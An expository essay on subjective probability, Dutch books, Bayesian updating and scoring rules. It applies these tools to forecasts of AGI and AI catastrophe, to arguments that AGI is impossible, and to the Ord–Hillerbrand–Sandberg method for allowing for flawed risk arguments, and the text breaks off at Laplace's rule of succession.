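# Assigning probabilities to claims about future AI, and when a small risk of catastrophe calls for action

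## What a subjective probability is and how it can be tested

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). People hold credences about elections and tomorrow's rain, and some now state them about the future of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 20%, according to Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a blog essay in favour of such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of disaster at 15% and considered herself an optimist, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay against using the numbers in government. No experiment can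 show which figure is better.

Many of these claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may have different machines in mind. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, so an estimate of its probability covers more than extinction.

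### Credence as a betting price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti after him wanted to measure belief by how people bet. De Finetti defined a person's credence in a claim by the price she would consider fair for a bet on it; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his definition in full. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. If a person would as soon buy the ticket as sell it at $20, her credence is 0.2, or 20%, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4 in favor.

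Taken literally, the betting definition has several problems. A person may refuse to bet at all, or her selling price may be well above her buying price. A hundred dollars also matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. And some bets pay out only when the money is worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A bet on human extinction has the same problem, so we can learn almost nothing about people's beliefs from the price they would pay for one. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair to both sides, whether or not she would place the bet.

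The betting picture also gives a reason why credences should obey the three basic rules of probability: every probability lies between 0 and 1; a claim that must be true has probability 1; and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster breaks the third rule by giving 10% to AGI arriving in 2027–2030 and 15% to its arriving in 2031–2035, but 20% to its arriving in the whole period 2027–2035. Given those probabilities, she should be willing to buy a $100 ticket on each of the two shorter periods, for $10 and $15, and to sell a $100 ticket on the whole period for $20.

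| What happens | The two tickets she bought for $25 | The ticket she sold for $20 | Her net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives in 2027–2030 | She collects $100 | She pays $100 | −$5 |
| AGI arrives in 2031–2035 | She collects $100 | She pays $100 | −$5 |
| AGI does not arrive by the end of 2035 | Nothing | Nothing | −$5 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called credences incoherent if they allow one. Conversely, John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman proved independently in 1955 that if a person's betting prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

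How much this proves is disputed. The forecaster can decline to trade, and a careless bookmaker who took the opposite side of all three bets would give her a certain $5 profit, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek. So the argument cannot rest on the claim that incoherent people go broke. Ramsey's own interpretation survives the objection better. On his reading, the forecaster has put two prices, $25 and $20, on the same thing, and which one she uses depends on how the offer is worded. That is a fault in her opinions whether or not anyone bets against her.

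This check is especially useful for claims about AI because nobody has to wait for an outcome to apply it. But it is a weak check, because coherence constrains how credences fit together and leaves the choice of number almost entirely open. A person who gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 90% is coherent as long as she gives 10% to its not arriving by then, and so is a person who gives the same two outcomes 0.001% and 99.999%.

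### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

The rule for revising a credence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is the probability she assigns to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

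In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by the end of 2035, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then runs a small company for a year without human help. She judges that she had a 60% chance of seeing this by now if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and her credence rises to 3/7, about 43%. A colleague who accepts the same ratio but started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) moves to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Although they agree on how strongly the evidence favors AGI by 2035, their credences still differ widely because they started with very different priors.

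The 60% and the 20% used in Bayes' rule are themselves judgements, and much of the argument about AI is over numbers like those. This is one reason for people who disagree to say in advance what evidence would change their estimates. Molly Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, and already thought such an attack 80% likely, would barely change her estimate if it happened. In Hickman's example she raises it to 10.2%, and Bayes' rule caps it at 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%, however strong she considers the evidence. Someone who had thought the attack very unlikely could revise their estimate much more. Each can see and question how far the other's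 estimate moves, decades before anyone learns whether the catastrophe happens.

### Calibration and scoring

Once outcomes are known, the first test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% probability, about a fifth of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

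A scoring rule is a formula that grades each probability against the outcome. Over many forecasts, the scores reflect both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Two scoring rules are widely used, and both give penalties, so lower scores are better. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
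- Logarithmic score: −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

For a forecast of 80% they come out as follows.

| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |
| The event does not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real credence. A penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *y* is not proper. If a forecaster believes 70% and says 70%, her expected penalty under that rule is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is only 0.30, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster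 could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). John McCarthy first stated the general idea clearly in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds that such rules also encourage care, since a careless estimate worsens the forecaster's expected score.

The choice between proper rules still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however many outcomes are observed. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two differ most over rare events. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty is unlimited, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty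 that no later forecasts can offset.

### Credence and confidence

A credence does not show how much evidence it rests on. Alexander illustrates this with two coins. A person gives heads a 50% chance both for a coin she knows to be fair and for one she suspects of bias without knowing which way. She has more confidence in the first number, meaning that it rests on more evidence and new evidence would move it less. Suppose she thinks the second coin lands one way 90% of the time, and considers heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. She tosses it and sees heads. The likelihood ratio is 9, so she now gives 90% to a bias towards heads, and her credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. For the fair coin it stays at 50%. Alexander concludes that a probability need not convey how much its owner knows, because anyone who cares can ask her. That seems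 right, but people do need to ask, because a bare "10%" in a newspaper leaves out how much evidence supports it.

### Why claims about AGI and catastrophe are hard to test

A weather forecaster has hundreds of outcomes to look back on after a year, but AGI and existential catastrophe can each arrive only once, if at all. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a set of past cases that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no event has one correct reference class and that events differ only in how closely past cases resemble them, but they think AI catastrophe is an extreme case. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, and in their view we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. AI's own record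 doesn't solve the problem either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the result would apply to today's systems, and the worry is about later ones.

Forecasts about future AI can also be hard to test because of how long they run. Many forecasts of catastrophe extend to 2100, when most of the people who made them will be dead. A forecast that AGI will arrive "eventually" has no deadline, so it can be confirmed but never refuted. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score any of the forecasts.

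Even a forecast with a near date may have no clear outcome. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% probability to human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A definition that a judge can apply tends to be narrower than what people care about, which is itself hard to judge. "Existential catastrophe" is even harder to judge, because half of its definition depends on whether a loss is permanent. It is also often unclear whether a forecaster assumes that governments will step in, which Hickman lists among the reasons why the figures vary so much. If a forecaster says 10%, governments act on the warning and no catastrophe follows, that outcome is hardly evidence against her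 forecast.

The last difficulty is that, even with a clear question and a short wait, the most likely outcome would barely distinguish between forecasters who disagree about a small risk. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2050, and another gives 0.002%. If 2050 passes without one, the likelihood ratio between them is 0.98, because the first had given that outcome 98% and the second 99.998%. An observer who had trusted them equally should now split her trust 49.5% to 50.5%. It would take about 150 separate questions of this kind, all resolved without a catastrophe, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecaster. Only a catastrophe would separate the two sharply, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first. Even then, their Brier scores would be close (0.96 against 1.00), though their logarithmic scores would be far apart (3.9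 against 10.8).

### Whether such a forecast means anything

A forecast can have content even if no likely outcome would count against it. A single event never refutes a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A 17% chance that a president will face impeachment is compatible with either result, and so is a 70% chance of rain. Outcomes can, however, test a person, group or method that produces many forecasts. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. If 17 or 20 of every hundred events to which the team gives 17% happen, the record is consistent with good forecasts and chance variation. If 35 happen, something is wrong with the team's numbers. If the team's record is good, an oil trader who needs a probability of impeachment would do better over the years with Samotsvety's figure than with a random one, which is about all people expect of a probability in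 ordinary life.

Forecasters who don't give a number usually use a word, and words are harder to check. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency planning a Mars mission might act quite differently in the two cases. Hickman cites an exercise in which the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what such phrases meant to them, and they read the same phrase very differently. Numbers also make it possible to track how a forecast changes and to score it once the outcome is known. On Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while one news outlet was running a piece headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Under the Brier score, the December forecast gets a penalty of 0.44 and the February one 0.09. This is a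 single question chosen by someone who knew the outcome, so it illustrates how scoring works but gives little evidence of skill. Judging skill requires scoring the whole list of questions, including the dull ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", but they don't consider forecasts of AI catastrophe meaningless, and they largely agree with Alexander that assigning a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. They doubt whether skill at forecasting other events carries over to AI catastrophe. A fine record on elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. Hickman suggests looking at records closer to the subject. If the pace of AI progress has repeatedly surprised someone, others have a reason to discount her views on where it leads. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept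 that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence about later milestones. Such a record bears fairly directly on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but much less on a forecast of what would happen afterwards, because nobody has a record of predicting that.

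## Turning the question "Is AGI possible?" into a probability

The question "Is AGI possible?" can stand for three claims of very different strength:

- AGI is possible in principle: no law of nature or mathematics rules it out.
- People will build AGI at some time.
- People will build AGI by a given date, say the end of 2100.

Building AGI by 2100 implies building it at some time, and building it at all implies that it is possible. A claim is never more probable than something it implies, so the probabilities can only stay level or fall from the top of the list to the bottom. The probability for 2100 is a product:

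P(AGI by 2100) = P(possible) × P(people ever build it, if it is possible) × P(they build it by 2100, if they ever do)

Suppose a forecaster puts the three factors at 95%, 80% and 50%. The 80% leaves room for humanity to ban AGI, lose interest in it or die out first. Her credence that people will ever build AGI is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, and her credence that they will do so by 2100 is 38%. If she became certain that AGI is possible, her figure for 2100 would rise only to 40%. If she were persuaded that it is probably impossible and lowered the first factor to 10%, that figure would fall to 4%. Someone who already thinks AGI is probably possible should therefore expect a good argument that it is impossible to change their forecast far more than another argument that it is possible.

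### How the definition moves the number

All three probabilities also depend on what counts as AGI. The 96% that forecasters were giving in 2024 was for *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, a question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2016). The figure was still 96% in late 2025, by which time about 2,800 people had made forecasts. The question's criteria describe an exam in which three interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. The prediction site Manifold copied these criteria for its own question, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*.

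Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96%, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they call this definition "watered down", because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. If they believed the forecast in the ordinary sense of "intelligence parity", they would want governments to treat a safe transition to AGI as a global priority. They can therefore consistently give parity by 2040 a 96% probability under this definition and a much lower one under the ordinary definition.

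Other definitions are stricter. Metaculus has a separate question about when someone will announce the first general AI system, and in one undated copy the median answer was August 2032, which means even odds by then. Manifold traders gave exam parity before 2030 a 74% chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two crowds differ and the copies may have different dates, but the stricter definition got the lower probability, as expected. If every machine that meets a strict definition also meets a loose one, the strict definition can't have the higher probability for the same date.

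An essayist at The Hinternet concluded that AGI is impossible because he defined it strictly, as a system that can already perform any intellectual task a human can. After readers objected, he conceded that AGI's defenders mean a system that could *learn* any such task. Such a system need not already know Karakalpak, a language of Uzbekistan, if it could learn the language. Using a looser definition, some philosophers argued in 2026 that AGI has already arrived. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin suspected that their case relied on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Anyone who accepts their definition and evidence should give all three claims a probability near 100%. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question, even when the definition stays the same. From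 here on, AGI again means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

### The brain as evidence that AGI is possible

People already do all intellectual work with brains, which are physical objects. The laws of physics therefore allow a physical object to do such work, and it is hard to see why they would rule out a manufactured one. No single brain does nearly all intellectual work, but if engineers had a machine that learned as well as one brain, they could copy it and train the copies in different fields.

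The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy turns this into an argument about computation in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer can solve large cases. Many arguments about intractability rely on an unproved but widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NP, which roughly means that for some problems, finding a solution is far harder than checking one. Suppose that producing a creature with human-level language is intractable if the conjecture is true. A physical process on Earth has nevertheless produced such creatures. Guerzhoy concludes that either the conjecture is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, and he finds it easier to doubt the conjecture.

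Anyone who asks whether AGI is possible must live on a planet where intelligence arose, however rare such planets are, so its evolution on Earth could have been an unlikely event. The existence of brains is therefore strong evidence that intelligence is possible but much weaker evidence that it is easy to produce. It is also very weak evidence about when AGI might be built. Evolution took billions of years, and engineers may need far less time or may never work out how to do it.

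Even to show that AGI is possible in principle, the argument depends on the assumptions that human abilities come entirely from the physical brain and that the machine may use whatever physics the brain uses. But most people who talk about AGI mean a program on a digital computer, and a brain could be entirely physical and still do something that no such program can.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

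The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that human brains, or at least human minds, do this. They start from a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. For a system S, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". If S proved G, then G would be false, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

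Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that a computer is a formal system in physical form, with its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. It can't prove its own Gödel sentence, G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concludes that the person is not that computer, and that the same reasoning applies to any other computer. Adding G to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new sentence it can't prove.

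Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a version in which he supposes that some formal system F captures all his reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F combined with the assumption that he is F. He therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of this combined system is true. But by Gödel's theorem the combined system can't prove that sentence, so F doesn't capture all his reasoning.

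Both versions require a person to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces this objection back to Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake, and that they drop a contradiction when they notice it. That may well be true, but people can drop every contradiction they notice without knowing whether any remain. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the rules behind human thought may be too complicated for anyone to write down. In that case, a person could be a machine and still be unable to construct her own G, the sentence that was supposed to show she isn't one.

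Even if the argument is sound, it would hardly lower any of the three probabilities. Lucas grants that we may one day build machines that do better than human minds in nearly all respects. He needs only one question that defeats the machine, even one he calls "rather niggling, even trivial", because he wants to prove that minds and machines are different. His argument would therefore rule out a computer that can do *everything* a mind can do, but not one that does nearly all intellectual work. Penrose thinks that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. This leaves open the possibility that a machine using the same physics might do what a digital computer can't.

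### The argument from intractability

A more recent argument concerns what is practical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, and hence that some algorithm behaves as people do. They introduce their argument with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and argue that nobody can find such an algorithm by machine learning in a realistic time.

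They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ chance + ε(n)

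Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success can't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n* either.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, she could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that a perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would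 show that none does. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method exists. From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

The proof's weak point is the distribution D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Those include the outputs of cryptographic functions, which people design to be unlearnable. Human behaviour has far more structure; chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour but fail on cryptographic functions, and the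 proof's link to Perfect-vs-Chance would then fail.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof rules out too much by applying it to tasks other than AGI. The proof doesn't depend on D being human behaviour, so the same steps would show that no one can train a computer to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, into categories. Researchers trained a computer to do this in 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

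This seems to me a decisive objection to the proof as published, though Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be unlearnable. To show that, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and explain why no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit it.

A repaired proof would also cover only one route, Dr. Ingenia's method of learning from samples of what people do. Engineers who copied the structure of a brain, or trained a system by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, would have different information to work from. A machine can also do people's work without behaving as people do.

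| Argument | What it would rule out, if sound | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lucas | A computer that can do everything a mind can | A computer that does nearly all intellectual work, by any date |
| Penrose | A computer program that captures all human mathematical reasoning | The same, and also a non-digital machine that uses the brain's physics |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Human-like AI that engineers build by learning from human behaviour, in any practical amount of time | AGI in principle, and AGI by other routes |

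### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

People often treat an argument like these as all or nothing. Either it convinces them and they say "impossible", or it doesn't and they ignore it. A better approach comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who were writing about small risks of large disasters. Let X be the event and let A be the claim that the argument about X is sound. X can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with A true or with A false, so by the third rule of probability

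P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This yields the formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar in P(X|A) means "given". A report that calculates the chance of a disaster provides only P(X|A), the chance of the disaster (X) given that the report's own reasoning is right (A).

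In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's reasoning is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the first half adds only about one in a billion. Her estimate is about a thousand times the report's, almost entirely because the reasoning might be flawed.

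The chance that the report is seriously flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. Other fields may have higher or lower rates than biomedicine.

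To estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, "Probing the Improbable" divides the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory and model must be adequate, and the calculations must be correct. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory lacked radioactive heating, which was still unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

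This division is very useful for the impossibility arguments, because both get their authority from mathematics. Gödel's theorem is beyond reasonable doubt, and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof of van Rooij and colleagues would work for arbitrary distributions. The doubtful part of each argument is the model, which in the first is the claim that a mind is a formal system that knows itself to be consistent, and in the second the claim that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution. A reader who gives the theory 99%, the model 20% and the calculations 99% should give the whole argument just under 20%.

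### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collision would create "strangelets", clumps of an exotic form of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the RHIC, an American collider, began operating, physicists used the rate of natural collisions in space to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

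After the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody is left to observe the planets that don't survive. They corrected for this and got an even lower figure, below one in a trillion per year. But experts had relied on the flawed argument for years without noticing the gap.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN built near Geneva, worried more about black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in 2008 with three successive arguments. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have produced black holes that were trapped inside the Earth and stars. If they were stable and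 neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each argument addresses the case where the previous one fails.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics, so Ord and colleagues asked how sure one would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of running the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified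 a figure that low, and they called for more analysis before the safety report was treated as final. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this does little to show whether their worry was justified, because a safe run was by far the most likely outcome under both their view and Mangano's figure.

### Putting numbers on an impossibility argument

Now let X be "people build AGI this century" and let A be "this argument that AGI is impossible is sound". If A is true, X can't happen, so P(X|A) is 0 and the first half of the formula disappears. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and would give AGI this century 30% if it isn't. Then

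P(X) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

The 30% is her credence when she sets the argument aside, and she needs other evidence to choose it. The answer changes in proportion to either input.

| Chance that the argument is sound | AGI has a 10% chance if it isn't | 30% if it isn't | 60% if it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
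| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

With the 30% figure, the probability falls to one in a million only if the reader gives the argument a 1 in 300,000 chance of being wrong. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues passed journal review even though its central step had a gap that a critic could explain in a few pages.

The table also assumes that the argument covers every route to AGI. If it covers only learning from human behaviour, P(X|A) is not 0. Suppose other routes would give AGI a 5% chance this century even if the argument is sound. The overall probability becomes 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 6.25%, and most of it now comes from the case in which the argument is sound.

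A second impossibility argument makes AGI much less probable if it is independent of the first, meaning that a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other no more likely. If each has a 95% chance of being sound, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The probability of AGI this century is then 0.30 × 0.0025 = 0.075%, a twentieth of the 1.5% given by the first argument alone. But if a flaw in the first argument would raise the chance of a flaw in the second to 60%, both fail with probability 3%, and the probability of AGI is 0.9%. The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from intractability seem closer to this dependent case. Each applies a theorem about abstract objects to human minds, and someone who finds that step faulty in one has a reason to suspect it in the other.

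If the reader later finds a fatal flaw in her only argument against AGI, her credence goes back to 30%. It doesn't go higher, because the flaw isn't evidence that AGI is possible.

The same correction applies to arguments that AGI is certain. One such argument might be that brains prove AGI is possible and companies have every incentive to build it, so progress will continue until they do. If a reader is 95% sure that this argument is sound, and thinks AGI this century has a 30% chance if it isn't, her overall probability should be 1 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 96.5%. If she is only 50% sure, it should be 65%. As van Rooij and colleagues point out, anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs to show that a practical way of finding it exists and that somebody has it. Guerzhoy's criticism of their paper doesn't undermine that point, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

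An argument that AGI this century is impossible and an argument that it is certain can't both be sound, so no one can coherently give each of them 95%. A reader who gives the first a 40% chance of being sound and the second a 30% chance has 30% left for the case in which both fail. If she uses the same fallback figure of 30% for the probability of AGI in that case, her overall probability is 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 39%.

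### Two objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flawed argument may overstate a probability as well as understate it. If a model gives AGI this century a 30% chance, doubts about the model are no reason by themselves to raise or lower that figure. But doubt about a figure of one in a billion can raise it noticeably and can't lower it by much, because almost every other probability is higher. Similarly, doubt about a figure of 99.9999% lowers it.

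A related worry is that the method would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism links dropping a pencil to catastrophe, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous and the risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. If the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, and the report's original estimate of one in a billion is right in that case, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

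The more serious objection is that P(X|not A) is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case, so anyone who allows for such errors ends up guessing. Ord and colleagues concede that, for the collider, we have very little idea what the number should be. I think this limits what the formula can do there. If physicists are wrong about black holes, the chance of disaster might be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and we can't use the formula to choose between them.

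The guess is more constrained for AGI, because brains show that general intelligence can exist and well-funded companies are trying to build it. If the impossibility arguments fail, there is no obvious reason for a figure like one in a trillion. A reader who considers 30% far too high can use 3% instead. If she thinks the impossibility argument has a 95% chance of being sound, she multiplies 3% by the remaining 5% and gets 0.15%, which is still 1,500 times one in a million.

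## Choosing a starting probability for AGI by a given date

In the last examples, the reader had to supply her own probability, 30% or 3%, that AGI arrives this century if the impossibility argument fails. One old way to choose such a number is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. This works for a die because everyone agrees on what the six possibilities are. The possibilities for AGI can be listed in several ways, and the resulting probability depends on which list is used.

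| How the possibilities are listed | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by the end of 2096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by that date, or not | 50% | 50% |
| Each of seven decades from 2027, or later or never | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Each of 70 years from 2027, or later or never | 14.1% | 98.6% |

The top row can't apply to both dates at once, since that would leave no chance of AGI arriving between 2037 and 2096. The other two rows are coherent but hardly better, because switching from decades to years cuts the chance of no AGI by 2096 from one in eight to one in 71 without any new evidence about AI.

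### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to an unknown chance of success, which is less arbitrary than applying it to a list of dates. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and considered every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. For AGI, each trial can be a year of research, which succeeds if someone builds AGI that year.

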